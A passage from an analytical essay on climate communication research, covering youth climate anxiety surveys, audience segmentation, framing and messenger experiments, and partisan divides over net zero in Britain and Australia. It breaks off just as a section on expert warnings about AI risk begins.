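| Humanity is doomed | 56% | 46% | 43% | 74% |
| I am hesitant to have children | 39% | 36% | 42% | 41% |
| Climate change makes me feel angry | 57% | 48% | 49% | 62% |
| Climate change makes me feel powerless | 56% | 48% | 47% | 59% |
| Climate change makes me feel optimistic | 31% | 24% | 26% | 46% |

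Participants did not know the survey was about climate change when they agreed to take part, so it shouldn't have attracted only worried people. The answers are harder to interpret, because most items allowed only yes, no or prefer not to say. Someone who briefly thinks "humanity is doomed" after a bad news story gives the same answer as someone who loses sleep over it. In India, large shares said yes to almost every item, including that they felt optimistic. Hickman and colleagues acknowledge that they used no standard scale of climate anxiety and didn't measure mental health. Avaaz, a campaign group, paid for the survey but had no role in the analysis.

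A 2026 *Scoping review* of research on young people shows that this is a wider problem. Researchers define climate anxiety, worry, concern and distress inconsistently, and the terms overlap. Some definitions emphasize feelings, and others emphasize thoughts or the effect on daily life. Two studies can therefore reach different conclusions about whether climate anxiety makes people act because one measured ordinary concern and the other measured distress.

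Hickman and colleagues argue that government inaction contributes to young people's distress. Participants who felt more betrayed by governments reported more negative thoughts about climate change (a correlation of 0.47), and the correlation was still 0.32 among people with the same level of worry. But some other correlations don't fit this explanation. Participants who felt more reassured by their governments reported a greater effect on their daily lives (0.21), and those who judged governments more harshly reported a slightly smaller effect (−0.1).

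Government reassurance probably doesn't cause disruption in people's lives. Young people in poorer countries tended to report more disruption, and those in India and the Philippines were also the most likely to say that governments took their concerns seriously. Pooling the countries could therefore make reassurance and disruption look connected even if they were unrelated within each country. Some people may also agree more readily with any statement, which would produce the same pattern.

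Recent studies give a mixed picture of hopelessness. In *Estimating the impacts of climate distress amongst an Australian youth population* (2026), 91% of participants were worried about the effects of climate change, and most did not believe their own actions made a difference. Yet participants felt "hopeless," "scared" and "depressed" the least of the emotions measured, well below "concerned," "worried" and "powerless." People can feel powerless as individuals without thinking the situation is hopeless. Average distress hardly changed over the following year.

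Children interviewed in the Galápagos for *Investigating perspectives and emotions on climate change among children and adolescents* (2026) seemed more fatalistic. Of them, 83% expressed sadness or loss, 70% fear or worry, and 43% frustration or anger. In a 2009 Swedish survey, 70% of children worried little or not at all, though the studies were thirteen years apart and the Galápagos depends heavily on its natural environment.

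*Climate change hopefulness, anxiety, and behavioral intentions among adolescents* (2025) cites evidence that climate anxiety often goes with more engagement, although intense anxiety sometimes leads to "eco-paralysis". The paper suggests that anxiety is most useful when people also have hope and ways of coping. Anger might also push people to act, but Hickman and colleagues counted how many young people felt angry without asking whether they had acted on it.

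Even if anxious people do act more, anxiety may not be the reason. Activism could itself make people anxious, since it involves reading about emissions and losing votes. Someone who cares a lot about nature might be both more anxious and more active, without either causing the other. A link between anxiety and withdrawal would be just as ambiguous, since depression can make people both anxious about the future and withdrawn. Surveying the same people again a year later helps to show which came first, but it doesn't rule out something else that caused both.

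None of this research shows that frightening articles made young people anxious. In *Young people feel like they have no future due to climate change*, Ritchie uses the 2021 survey to argue for a less hopeless story about the future. That may be good advice, but the survey had no question about what participants had read. They might have been just as worried after living through a flood or hearing a calm, accurate lecture.

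### What each side gets right

Wallace-Wells was right that alarming messages get attention and spread, as both his article's readership and the tournament suggest. He was also right to doubt that frightening facts would lead ordinary readers to deny climate change, since average belief did not fall.

Mann was closer to the truth about effort, since the gloomy facts made people less willing, for whatever reason, to do a tedious task for the climate. They may also have reduced policy support among people who already doubted climate change. He and Friedlingstein also had a point about exaggeration, which was easy for Cass to attack. That is a reason to be accurate, but it doesn't count against accurately describing a terrible risk.

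"Paralyzing" is too strong a word for what the experiments found. Participants planted fewer trees within minutes of reading bad news, which is weak evidence that they had given up on addressing climate change. The experiments also don't support Wallace-Wells's main hope, that frightened readers would demand action from governments. The gloomy facts did not noticeably raise average support for climate policy, and the tournament didn't measure protests or votes.

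Other experts might not have guessed much better. In a forecasting experiment linked to the tournament, behavioral scientists and members of the public predicted how the interventions would affect American participants. The scientists did better than the public on belief and policy support, but neither group accurately predicted the effects on tree planting.

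## Fitting climate messages to audiences: segments, frames and messengers

A climate message that raises support slightly on average might work better if communicators tailored it to different groups. Audience segmentation, which divides the public by beliefs or values, is meant to help them decide who should get which version. They can then change the frame (the aspect of climate change the message emphasizes) or the messenger.

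### How researchers found six Americas

The best-known climate segmentation, "Global Warming's Six Americas," comes from researchers at Yale and George Mason universities. *Identifying Like-Minded Audiences for Global Warming Public Engagement Campaigns* (Maibach, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2011) describes how they built it from a fall 2008 survey of 2,164 American adults. The researchers grouped respondents using latent class analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of people who answer many questions in similar ways. The analysis used 36 questions about what respondents believed about global warming, how involved they were in the issue, what they did about it and how they wanted the country to respond.

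The researchers had to choose the number of groups themselves. They tried five, six and seven, and chose six because those groups were easier to interpret, although seven fit the data slightly better. The table combines their 2008 shares with those from George Mason University's *Global Warming's Six Americas, Fall 2023*.

| Group | Typical view of global warming | Fall 2008 | October 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
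| Alarmed | Certain it is happening, very worried, already acting | 18% | 28% |
| Concerned | Convinced it is serious, but less involved | 33% | 29% |
| Cautious | Less certain, and sees no personal threat | 19% | 15% |
| Disengaged | Has hardly thought about it | 12% | 6% |
| Doubtful | Unsure it is happening, or thinks the causes are natural | 11% | 11% |
| Dismissive | Rejects it and opposes action | 7% | 11% |

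The groups run from most to least worried, but the most involved people are at both ends. In 2008 the Dismissive had given global warming slightly more thought than the Concerned had, and they were almost as unwilling to change their minds as the Alarmed. The Disengaged were the most willing. Researchers who used the same questions in Australia found six similar groups and the same pattern of involvement, according to *Comparative analysis of Australian climate change and COVID-19 vaccine audience segments*.

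The people whose opinions are easiest to shift pay the least attention to climate change, so many of them will never see a campaign's message.

### How the shares have moved

Between the first survey and late 2009, the Alarmed shrank sharply and the Dismissive grew, though both groups had moved part of the way back by mid-2010. Measurement error probably doesn't explain these shifts, because two surveys taken within a month of each other gave shares no more than three percentage points apart. Maibach and colleagues suspected the recession, the coverage of climate scientists' stolen emails ("Climategate") and industry-funded denial campaigns.

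The Alarmed grew to 33% of Americans in September 2021, then fell to 26% by the end of 2022 (Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues, *Global Warming's Six Americas, December 2022*). In fall 2024, the Alarmed were again at 26%, the Cautious were at 18%, and the Alarmed and Concerned together made up 54% (Leiserowitz, Maibach and Rosenthal, *Global Warming's Six Americas, Fall 2024*).

The apparent growth in concern depends heavily on the starting year. The combined share of the Alarmed and Concerned rose 16 points between 2013 and 2023 but only seven between 2014 and 2024, mainly because it was 40% in 2013 and 47% a year later. It was already 51% in 2008, so it grew by about three points over the 16 years to 2024, although more of the people in these two groups are now Alarmed.

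A three-point change is also within the uncertainty of the method. The 2008 shares come from all 36 questions, while the 2023 survey used a four-question version introduced in 2018. *From eco-consciousness to apathy*, a paper on a different climate questionnaire, reports that the four-question version puts people in the right group about 70% of the time. Even a 15-question version correctly placed only 60% of the Doubtful, compared with 84% of the whole sample. A campaign that relies on a short questionnaire will therefore send many people a message written for a different group.

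The groups partly follow party lines. In 2023, 82% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were Alarmed or Concerned, counting independents with the party they lean toward. The Republican share was 22% a year earlier. A campaign aimed at "skeptical Republicans" would therefore misjudge more than a quarter of Republicans.

### What the six groups predict

Maibach and colleagues tested how well the groups predicted support for nine climate policies. Group membership alone accounted for 41% of the variation in support, compared with 12% for political ideology and 1% for demographics such as age, income and race. Adding ideology and demographics to group membership did not improve the prediction.

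This result is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers formed the groups partly from answers about how much the United States, companies and citizens should do about global warming. People who want the country to do more will tend to support policies that do more. The result shows that the groups summarize climate opinion well, but ideology was at a disadvantage in the comparison because it was measured with a single question about politics in general.

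Support also varied widely by policy. On a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support), the Dismissive, the least concerned Americans, rated research into renewable energy 2.96 on average. That was higher than the 2.50 average that the Alarmed, the most concerned, gave to a higher gasoline tax with the revenue returned through lower income taxes. A campaign that wants broad support may gain more by choosing a different policy than by rewriting its message.

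Behavior at home differed less between the groups than political and consumer behavior did. The Alarmed were much more likely than others to reward or punish companies over their emissions, but only modestly ahead in turning down the thermostat. Maibach and colleagues therefore suggested talking to the Dismissive about saving energy without mentioning global warming. They recommended asking the Alarmed to press politicians, since only about one in four had contacted an elected official in the past year. For the Cautious and Disengaged, they proposed stories and an emphasis on health.

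They also wrote that campaigns that target specific audiences and tailor their materials are more likely to succeed. Their survey couldn't test this, because its respondents saw no messages. They based the claim on experience from marketing, public health and politics, where targeting is standard practice.

A campaign can know what people think without knowing what will change their minds. Suppose a general message raises support by two points among both the Cautious and the Doubtful, and separate messages written for each group do the same. The separate messages cost more and achieve no more, even though the groups differ in almost every opinion. To show that segmentation helps, researchers would have to randomly assign people within a group to a message tailored to them, a general one or one tailored to another group, and find that the first raised support the most.

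Leiserowitz and colleagues base their advice on what each group wants to know. The Alarmed and Concerned most want to hear about solutions, while the Cautious and Doubtful want to hear more about evidence and causes, so they may respond best to messages about the scientific consensus. But consensus messages hardly change support for climate policy, so aiming them at the Cautious and Doubtful can't achieve much unless these groups respond very differently from other people.

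### Seven British segments

Climate Outreach's *What is Britain Talks Climate?* describes a way of dividing the public by core beliefs and values instead of opinions about climate. Climate Outreach, a British charity, takes its groups from More in Common, an organization that studies social division. The project began in 2020 with a survey of more than 10,000 people, according to the Centre for Alternative Technology's summary, *Britain Talks Climate*.

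The original seven groups were progressive activists, civic pragmatists, disengaged battlers, established liberals, loyal nationals, disengaged traditionalists and backbone conservatives (Walker, *Communicating about climate change using audience segmentation*). Organizations can sort their own audience with 16 questions about values and beliefs. The charity SOS-UK did this with 1,655 students in August 2022 (*Students Talk Climate*).

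Grouping people by values can separate those who reach the same conclusion for different reasons. More in Common's *Shattered Britain* describes two newer groups that are skeptical of net zero, the goal of cutting greenhouse gas emissions to a level that natural or technical removal can balance. The Dissenting Disruptors worry that climate policy raises costs for ordinary people while wealthy interests benefit. The Traditional Conservatives dislike rapid change and government overreach and prefer market-based solutions. The American questions might classify many people from both groups as Doubtful, but an argument about who pays would address the first group's objection and leave most of the second's unanswered.

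The disadvantage of grouping people by values is that values are less directly related to the opinion a campaign wants to change. Two people can both respect tradition and disagree about wind farms. Groups based on answers to climate questions will usually predict climate opinion better, though partly because those answers are themselves climate opinions. The same circularity weakens the American result.

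Grouping people by values might still be more useful to an organization that works on several issues, because groups based on climate views don't necessarily carry over to other subjects. The Australian researchers found that climate skeptics can be enthusiastic about vaccines, so they don't necessarily reject science in general. But values-based groups also have to be tested on each new issue, because a person's group may predict their view of net zero and be little help in predicting their view of vaccines.

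The British groups have also changed. Climate Outreach's 2025 update of the project, Britain Talks Climate & Nature, still had seven groups, but More in Common had revised them. Campaigners who had written materials for the 2020 groups had to work out which of the revised groups those people now belonged to.

In *The Seven British Segments*, Climate Outreach says it knows that going deeper than left and right works for public engagement. The organization is judging its own method, and its survey of values, like the American survey, can't confirm that the method works. *Reviewing Britain's seven segments* also reports that some messages appeal across British society and that people respond well to hearing how climate action benefits their health. A campaign could use those messages without dividing its audience into segments.

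Cost used to be a strong argument against tailoring. Maibach and colleagues thought many organizations couldn't afford separate campaigns or didn't want to run them. Language models now make it cheap to write a separate message for each group or even each person. In their review *Climate Change Communication in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Schäfer, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe companies using AI to target their sustainability messages, but find little systematic research on the effects. They also cite evidence that conversations with AI can reduce climate skepticism. A conversation can address the particular objection a person raises, unlike a message written for the Doubtful as a group. Opponents of climate policy can use the same tools, and Schäfer, Chen and colleagues warn that AI lowers the cost of coordinated manipulation.

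### Purity and patriotism

Framing experiments come closer to testing whether tailoring works, because they compare how people with different politics respond to the same versions of a message. Moral reframing means arguing for a policy in terms of values the audience already holds. In *The Moral Roots of Environmental Attitudes* (2013), Feinberg and Willer argued that environmentalists mostly talk about harm and care, which matter especially to liberals. Conservatives care more than liberals do about purity, so an argument about contamination might reach them better.

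In an experiment with about 300 people, one group read a harm message about the damage people do to nature, another read a purity message about how pollution contaminates the environment and people's bodies, and a control group read an unrelated text. Liberals had more favorable environmental attitudes than conservatives after the harm message, as usual, but the difference largely disappeared after the purity message.

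This result is striking for one short text, but each version had only about 100 readers, and only some of them were conservatives, so the estimate of how conservatives responded is imprecise. Worrying about contamination is also different from worrying about warming. Far more Republicans worry about polluted drinking water than about global warming, so a message about dirty water appeals to a concern that many of them already have.

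*Red, White, and Blue Enough to Be Green* (Wolsko, Ariceaga and Seiden, 2016) applied the idea more directly to climate change. Its message presented protecting the environment as a way to show patriotism, respect authority and keep nature pure. Across three experiments, conservatives who read it moved toward more pro-environmental positions. Because the message combined all three values, the experiments don't show whether an appeal to patriotism alone would have worked.

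Bernauer and McGrath (2016) found in *Simple Reframing Unlikely to Boost Public Support for Climate Policy* that arguments about the economy, health and stronger communities did not reliably raise Americans' support for climate policy compared with the usual argument about avoiding climate damage. Their survey experiments tested a common suggestion from campaigners, that people who are unmoved by climate risks will support the same policies for their side benefits.

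Both sets of results can be correct. A benefit such as cleaner air gives people another reason to support a policy, while a moral frame may also suggest that people like them support it. Under Kahan's theory, the moral frame should matter more. But Bernauer and McGrath measured support for policy, which messages rarely change much, and the small early experiments may have overestimated the effects they measured.

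*Influencing Climate Change Attitudes in the United States* (Rode et al., 2021) pooled 76 American experiments. The messages had an average effect of 0.08 standard deviations, with 0.12 on belief in climate change and 0.04 on policy support. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, that would be three points for belief and one point for policy support. Neither the type of message nor the audience's politics made a statistically significant difference to the size of the effect.

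This weakens the case for segmentation, which helps only if different people respond to different messages. The 63-country tournament's comparison of liberals and conservatives gave a similar result. But the meta-analysis doesn't rule out small differences, and most of the experiments it pooled were not designed to match messages to groups.

Effects this small also make tailoring hard to test. If a tailored message beat a general one by 0.05 standard deviations among the Doubtful, researchers would need about 12,500 Doubtful people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Doubtful make up 11% of the public, so researchers would have to screen more than 110,000 Americans to find that many.

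### Conservative messengers outside the laboratory

Changing who delivers a climate message has looked more promising than changing its argument. Republicans were the most persuasive speakers in Benegal and Scruggs's 2018 experiment on correcting false climate claims. But participants had to read the corrections, whereas a campaign has to reach its audience and hold people's attention.

Goldberg and colleagues (2021) tested conservative messengers under those conditions in *Shifting Republican Views on Climate Change through Targeted Advertising*. A month-long online campaign showed Republicans in two competitive congressional districts advertisements featuring speakers they might trust, including conservative, military and religious figures. Surveys of 1,600 people showed that the campaign led to an increase of several percentage points in Republicans' understanding that climate change is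 happening, human-caused and harmful.

This is some of the best evidence that a trusted messenger can work outside a survey, because people saw the advertisements among other content and could scroll past them. Field experiments normally compare everyone the campaign targeted, including those who didn't watch, with everyone it didn't target. If a campaign raises belief by three points across its target group but only half the group noticed the advertisements, the effect on that half is about six points, assuming the rest did not change.

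The size of the effect is still uncertain. With 1,600 people divided evenly into two groups, a simple comparison of percentages has a margin of error of about five points when opinion is evenly split. Using people's earlier answers can reduce that margin, but looking only at Republicans increases it. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the speakers from the effect of what they said, because Republicans might have responded to the same arguments from someone else. The main gains were in beliefs about climate change, which in other experiments move more easily than support for policy.

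### How quickly the effects fade

*Time and Skeptical Opinion Content Erode the Effects of Science Coverage on Climate Beliefs and Attitudes* (Nyhan, Porter and Wood, 2022) examined what happens after people read a persuasive message. The study surveyed the same Americans in four waves, with 2,898 people still taking part in the last one, and randomly assigned what participants read. Some first read news articles about the science of climate change. In later waves, participants read more science coverage, articles about the parties' disagreement, opinion pieces by skeptics, or something unrelated.

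The science articles immediately made people's beliefs more accurate and raised support for government action, including among Republicans and people who had rejected human-caused warming. These gains faded between survey waves. Reading a skeptical opinion piece weakened them further and could cancel them out.

Articles about partisan conflict did not have that effect, which is puzzling if party cues drive climate opinion. Perhaps participants already knew where the parties stood, so they learned nothing new from another article. A skeptic's column, by contrast, gave them reasons to discount what they had read. The result fits the idea that party cues matter most while an issue is new, but the experiment did not test it.

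If effects fade, we can learn little from a single exposure about a campaign that repeats its message for years. Repetition, as in the eight-week smartphone experiment, could maintain an effect even if the effect doesn't grow. It also gives opponents more time to reply, and the side that can keep campaigning longer has an advantage.

### Frames in open competition

In a campaign, unlike a survey experiment, people can miss a frame, hear opponents attack it or forget it. If a patriotic message raised support by four points among conservatives who read it, little of that gain might survive a campaign, as the invented numbers below illustrate.

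| | Effect on support among all conservatives |
| --- | --- |
| Everyone reads the message, as in a survey | +4.0 points |
| Only 30% notice it | +1.2 points |
| 20% also see an opposing message that lowers support by four points | +0.4 points |
| Half of the remaining effect fades before the vote | +0.2 points |

Opponents can also appeal to the same value. Patriotism can justify mining American coal as easily as building American wind turbines. If both sides claim to be patriotic, conservatives must decide which to believe, and many will rely on the speaker's party, the cue that the frame was supposed to replace.

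A tailored message may also reach people it wasn't meant for. If an environmental group tells conservatives that climate action is about national strength and tells liberals that it is about global justice, it can expect someone to publish the two messages side by side. Participants in an experiment see only the version assigned to them, so researchers don't observe how people react when they learn that a campaign tells different audiences different things.

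Messengers are harder to copy than frames, because an opponent can't easily invent a Republican general who worries about the climate. But opponents can attack him, and his own party can disown him. Republican voters trust such a speaker partly because he is a Republican in good standing, and they may stop trusting him if he loses that standing by speaking up on climate change.

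## Britain, Australia and other countries: where climate divides the public

For decades, British Conservatives could support climate policy without the risk to their standing in the party that American Republicans face. Margaret Thatcher called for an international agreement on climate change in 1989. Nearly all of Parliament backed the Climate Change Act of 2008, which set legally binding limits on Britain's emissions, and in 2019 Theresa May's Conservative government raised the target to net zero by 2050. Britain did not split over climate science as America did, which suggests that conservative values alone are not enough to make people reject it.

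### Ideology and skepticism in 25 countries

Hornsey, Harris and colleagues (2016) analyzed 25 polls and 171 academic studies from 56 countries in *Meta-analyses of the determinants and outcomes of belief in climate change*. They found that party predicted belief in climate change better than any other demographic characteristic. Belief had a correlation of 0.30 with support for a more left-wing party, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Its correlation with calling oneself liberal or left-wing was 0.15, and with education 0.12. They concluded that belief follows party more closely than it follows underlying ideology.

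But all the party data came from American and Australian polls, while the ideology data included a survey of 32 countries. If Americans and Australians are unusually divided over climate change, party would look more important than ideology even if the two mattered equally in every country.

Three of the four researchers later asked people in 25 countries and territories the same questions, in the spring of 2016. The table shows how strongly right-wing views correlated with doubt that humans cause climate change.

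| Country | Correlation between right-wing views and skepticism | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 0.44 | 0.30 to 0.57 |
| Australia | 0.30 | 0.15 to 0.45 |
| Canada | 0.16 | 0.01 to 0.32 |
| United Kingdom | 0.08 | −0.08 to 0.25 |
| France | 0.01 | −0.15 to 0.17 |
| Germany | −0.04 | −0.21 to 0.13 |
| India | −0.20 | −0.37 to −0.04 |

Left-right position accounted for about 19% of the variation in climate skepticism in the United States, 9% in Australia and less than 1% in Britain. The correlation between the two averaged about 0.08 outside the United States, and it was significantly smaller than the American one in every other country studied except Australia.

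The samples were small, about 160 people per country after the researchers removed those who failed an attention check, so the British correlation could be as high as 0.25. The scale's labels can also distort the correlation. When Australians placed themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative instead of left to right, it dropped from 0.30 to 0.10, perhaps because Australia's main conservative party is the Liberal Party.

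The survey also included the value scales that Kahan uses. Hierarchical values correlated with skepticism at 0.39 in the United States and 0.36 in Australia, but at 0.11 in Britain and −0.05 in Japan. So the values that predict climate doubt in Kahan's American samples produce it only where something in a country's politics connects them to climate change.

### Willing to pay, and sure that others aren't

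In 2021 and 2022 the economist Peter Andre and his colleagues surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. They found that 69% would give 1% of their income to fight global warming and 89% wanted their government to do more. They also found that 86% thought people in their country should try to fight warming, a share that was above two thirds in 119 of the countries. Evans (2024) interviewed the researchers about the results in *Why global support for climate action is 'systematically underestimated'*.

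People thought others were much less willing to contribute. On average they guessed that 43% of others in their country would, according to Our World in Data's *More people care about climate change than you think* (2024), and in every country the average guess was lower than the share who said they would. Some people who guessed low may have doubted that others would really pay. The survey can't show whether they were right, because nobody had to pay.

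In both Britain and the United States, 48% said they would contribute, compared with 83% in Bangladesh. Although ideology and skepticism are less closely linked in Britain, Britons were no more willing to pay than Americans. Andre and colleagues warned against reading their results as support for particular policies. As British opinion since 2019 has shown, that support depends on whether people think a policy works, whether it seems fair and who is backing it.

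### Britain: stable belief, falling approval

The polling company Deltapoll has asked about the net zero law every year since 2019 (Fisher 2026, *Net Zero by 2050 law loses majority support*).

| View of the net zero law | 2019 | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approve | 60% | 59% | 52% | 46% |
| Disapprove | 8% | 11% | 18% | 19% |
| Neither, or don't know | 32% | 30% | 30% | 36% |

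Over the same seven years, the share of Britons who said climate change is happening and mostly due to humans went from 61% to 60%. The 2026 survey took place in August, near the end of the hottest British summer on record.

Judging by Fisher's figures for belief and approval, most of the decline in approval of the law came from people who think humans are mostly responsible for climate change. Their approval fell from 77% in 2019 to 58% in 2026, while everyone else's fell from 33% to 25%. This assumes that the people who held this belief were largely the same in both surveys.

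Politicians had moved first. In September 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government delayed the ban on new petrol and diesel cars. Kemi Badenoch, who became Conservative leader in 2024, called the 2050 net zero target impossible in March 2025. That October she announced that a Conservative government would repeal the 2008 Climate Change Act. Ward (2025) rebutted her announcement in *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act*. Reform UK, Nigel Farage's party to the right of the Conservatives, calls the net zero policy "net stupid zero." The cross-party agreement has largely collapsed, according to the University of Manchester's *Abandoning net zero could backfire on Labour, new research warns*.

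Voters on the right have only partly followed their parties. In August 2026, 39% of Conservative supporters approved of the law, more than disapproved. Among Reform supporters, 31% approved and 35% disapproved. Most Labour, Liberal Democrat and Green supporters approved. Fisher thinks this partisan pattern suggests that Farage and Badenoch play a role, though he says the causes are hard to identify. The Conservative figure is also hard to compare with earlier years, because the voters most hostile to net zero may have left for Reform.

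The think tank IPPR and the research group Persuasion UK studied whether climate policy was driving voters to Reform. Only 4% of those who had switched from Labour gave climate or net zero as a reason, according to LabourList's *The public support net zero; Labour should too* (2026). Voters became more likely to oppose net zero after moving to Reform. They seem to have adopted their new party's position, although people are not always good judges of why they changed party.

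IPPR and Persuasion UK dispute that there has been a public backlash. Their analysis of three years of YouGov polling put support for the 2050 target above 60%, as reported in Left Foot Forward's *New research reveals what the public really thinks about net-zero* (2026). IPPR is a center-left think tank, and both outlets support the left, but their figures don't necessarily conflict with Deltapoll's. Figures pooled over three years can hide a recent decline, people support a target more readily than a law, and Deltapoll's survey came five months later. Both sets of figures show that outright opponents are a minority. Between 2025 and 2026, approval in Deltapoll's surveys fell six points, while disapproval rose only one.

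Supporters of different parties can come to disagree more about the science while national belief stays stable. In Gallup's American polls, the party gap widened even though the national average ended up where it had been in 2008. Fisher reports approval of the law by party but not belief, so a similar change could have happened in Britain without appearing in his figures.

### Australia: the carbon price and after

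Australia's main parties also once agreed on emissions trading, in which companies buy and sell a limited number of permits to emit. Both Labor and the Coalition, a conservative alliance of the Liberal and National parties, promised it at the 2007 election. Two years later the Liberals replaced their leader, Malcolm Turnbull, who had backed Labor's version, with Tony Abbott, who opposed it. Labor's Julia Gillard promised before the 2010 election that there would be no carbon tax, then introduced a carbon price in July 2012. Abbott attacked it as a tax on families, won the 2013 election and repealed it in 2014.

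The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, has tracked opinion through most of this period. The share of Australians who called global warming a serious and pressing problem, to be tackled even at significant cost, fell from 68% in 2006 to 36% in 2012, the lowest point in the series in the Lowy Institute's *2025 Report* (2025). Lowy published the 2012 result before the carbon price took effect, so higher bills from the price can't have caused the fall, though warnings about them might have.

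Public concern can drop sharply without a partisan argument. In Britain, concern about global warming fell from 82% in 2005/06 to 60% in the early 2010s, according to Our World in Data, when the main parties still agreed on the issue. The comparison with Australia is limited, because the survey questions were different and the financial crisis, which may explain much of Britain's decline, was milder in Australia.

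The Coalition adopted net zero by 2050 in 2021, under Scott Morrison. Labor won the next election and wrote the target into law in 2022. In November 2025, six months after a heavy election defeat, first the Nationals and then the Liberals dropped the target. There had been little public demand for this. At the 2025 election, voters preferred Labor on nine of ten policy areas, including environmental ones, according to the Australian Election Study.

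However, the share of respondents giving Lowy's most urgent answer fell from 57% in 2024 to 51% in 2025 and 49% in 2026 (Lyons-Jones, 2026). Most of that decline came before the Coalition abandoned the target, so the decision can't have caused it, though earlier attacks on climate policy may have contributed.

The Lowy Institute's *Climate change* (2026) combines belief in warming and willingness to pay in one question. Respondents can choose to act now despite significant costs (49%), to act gradually at low cost (35%), or to avoid any costs until we are sure warming is a problem (16%). Someone who moves from the first answer to the second may be just as sure that the planet is warming. Between 2024 and 2026, the first answer fell eight points and the third rose from 12% to 16%, so roughly half of the fall seems to have gone to gradual action and half to waiting.

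The party gap on this question was wide before the Coalition's turn. In 2025, 66% of Australians who leaned toward Labor gave the most urgent answer, compared with 27% of those who leaned toward the Coalition. Voters are also partly split over the science. *Anxieties for 2050*, a survey of almost 2,000 adults for the ethicist Clive Hamilton, asked how hot people expected Australia to become. More than a third of Coalition voters thought the climate wouldn't change at all, according to a news report that Lethal Heating republished.

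The Coalition has not recovered in the polls since dropping its net zero target. Its support fell to a record low of 17% in June 2026, and One Nation, a party to its right whose support had grown, had gained mostly from the Coalition, according to The Straits Times' *Australia's ruling Labor Party retakes poll lead from right-wing One Nation* (2026). Inflation and interest rates probably mattered more than climate policy, and nobody knows how the Coalition would have done had it kept the target.

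### Why some countries split

Fossil fuel interests may help explain why climate divides some countries more than others. In the 25-country survey, the link between right-wing views and climate skepticism was stronger where emissions per person were higher. The researchers suggest that high emissions may reflect both the industry's stake in a country and the sacrifices its people expect to make. Their measure can't separate the influence of coal companies from voters' fear of expensive electricity.

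Fossil fuels also don't explain well when climate becomes a partisan issue. Australia was already a major coal exporter in 2007, when both sides of politics promised emissions trading. Britain closed its last coal power station in 2024, while approval of net zero was falling. A large fossil fuel industry may make a partisan fight more likely without determining when it starts.

Two-party competition is a plausible explanation for the climate divide in the United States, where each side gains by making the other's position unpopular, and for Abbott's campaign in Australia, but not for the divide in Britain. The two main British parties agreed on climate policy in 2008, when they dominated Parliament, and the Conservatives turned against net zero while losing voters to a third party. Australia's Coalition was likewise under pressure from One Nation. A conservative party may be able to keep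 a moderate climate policy only while its right-wing voters have no viable alternative.

Partisan media probably contribute to these differences, but ownership alone can't explain them. Rupert Murdoch's companies have long owned major newspapers in Britain and Australia as well as Fox News, yet the British agreement lasted for years. According to LabourList, 71% of online news coverage of net zero in 2025 was negative, while about a quarter of the public opposed it. The coverage apparently didn't persuade most readers, since just 15% of voters named net zero as a main cause of rising energy bills.

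The coverage may have more influence on politicians. Left Foot Forward reports that Conservative MPs underestimated public support for net zero by 18 percentage points, and that most Labour MPs underestimated it too. A politician who mistakes hostile headlines for public opinion could abandon a popular policy and then make it less popular by attacking it. Merkley and Stecula similarly suggest that the American doubt campaign worked mainly through Republican officeholders.

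Household costs matter, but British opinion hasn't followed them closely. Energy prices surged in 2022, yet approval of the net zero law was 56% that April and 59% in July 2023. It fell later, after leading Conservatives had begun to back away from net zero. People may tolerate high bills until a politician they trust blames climate policy for them. If so, costs and party cues shape opinion together.

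Agreement among political leaders explains the timing best. British approval held near 60% while the main parties supported the law and fell after they stopped. But leaders also respond to voters, and one country's trend is weak evidence. The fall in British concern before the early 2010s also shows that agreement among leaders doesn't keep the public worried, and at most keeps worry from dividing along party lines.

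In 1987, governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and no large public movement arose to deny the science. But substitutes for the chemicals were fairly cheap, which may be why governments agreed. That makes the episode weaker evidence that elite agreement prevents public division.

### Accepting the science, rejecting the policy

In the 2016 meta-analysis, belief in climate change correlated at 0.38 with putting the environment ahead of the economy, 0.32 with support for specific policies and 0.21 with support for a carbon price. Belief predicted support less well as proposals became more concrete and costly. It was also a weaker predictor of support for a carbon price outside the United States. Americans may treat the science and the policy as a single partisan question, while people elsewhere may find it easier to accept the science but oppose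 the policy.

Claire Coutinho, a former energy secretary, made the Conservative case against net zero in a party conference speech reprinted in Bradley's *The Wages of Climate Hysteria*. She argued that expensive energy was closing British factories, and that importing their products from countries powered by coal would put more carbon in the atmosphere. Someone can accept everything climate scientists say and still find that argument persuasive. A reply has to address prices, factories and imports, because repeating that 97% of scientists agree would not answer it.

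The same applies to any risk that most people already recognize. In June 2026, for example, 64% of Australians told the Lowy Institute (2026) that the risks of AI outweigh its benefits, but this does not show what they would accept to reduce those risks.

People who dislike a climate target may still like some of the policies that would help meet it. In 2025, 82% of Australians supported subsidies for renewable energy (Lowy Institute's *Global warming* (2026)), but in 2026, 38% thought reaching net zero would help the economy and 38% thought it would harm it. IBTimes UK's *Reform UK Leadership Humiliated As Nearly Half Of Core Grassroots Voters* describes a poll in which, among people who had voted for Reform in England's local elections, 43% preferred a solar farm nearby and 23% preferred fracking. The Energy and Climate Intelligence Unit, which supports net zero, sponsored the poll, and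 respondents who preferred one option did not necessarily want either.

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, surveyed 40,000 people in 20 countries and found that support for a climate policy depended on whether people thought it would cut emissions, leave them worse off or hurt the poor most, as Our World in Data recounts. Some participants watched a video about the effects of climate change, others watched one about how particular policies work, and a third group watched both. The video about climate change raised support least, the one about policies raised it much more, and the two together raised it most. In Britain, nearly half of the people who don't approve of the net zero law already believe that humans are causing climate change, so a campaign aimed at them would do better to start by explaining the policies.

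## Expert warnings about AI, from the 2023 extinction statement to the 2026 calls for a slowdown

Climate communicators could build campaigns on the 97% figure because it measures expert agreement on a narrow question about something already happening, whether humans are warming the planet. AI has no close equivalent. The main question about AI existential risk is whether systems nobody has built yet will escape human control, and experts can answer it only with a probability. Their best-known warnings are signed statements.

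Signatures show who agrees with a claim but not what share of the field does. A thousand signatories could be 5% or 95% of the researchers qualified to sign a letter. Cook and colleagues' climate figure, by contrast, came from a fixed set of papers.

### What the signatories agreed to

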